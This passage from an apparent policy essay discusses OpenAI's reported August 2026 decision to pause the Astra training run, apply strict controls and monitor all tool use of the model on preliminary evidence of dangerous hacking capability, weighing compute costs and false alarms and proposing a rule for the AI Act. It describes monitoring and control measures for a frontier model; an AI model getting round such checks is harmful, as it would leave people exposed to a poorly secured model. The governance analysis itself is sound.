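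OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 shows that weak evidence can be enough to justify tightening controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra, and extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools, when it had only preliminary evidence that the model might meet the Critical threshold. If further tests had shown that Astra was below the threshold, OpenAI would have lost time and money. If it had instead relaxed its controls on equally weak evidence that Astra was harmless, and been wrong, it would have left a model with strong hacking abilities poorly secured.

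Precautions can still require a lot of computation and delay work. The monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covered, and many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Help Net Security also reports that OpenAI gave priority to moving its safety and alignment work, which suggests that the new controls had disrupted some of that too. A company or regulator that reacted to every faint signal would waste a lot of effort and might start ignoring the signals. Companies and regulators should therefore record false alarms as well as missed dangers.

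A workable rule would let a forecast raise the safety requirements for a training run, but let only tests of the trained model lower them again. The AI Act's early notification duty already lets a forecast raise requirements, but Article 52(2) could also let one lower them.
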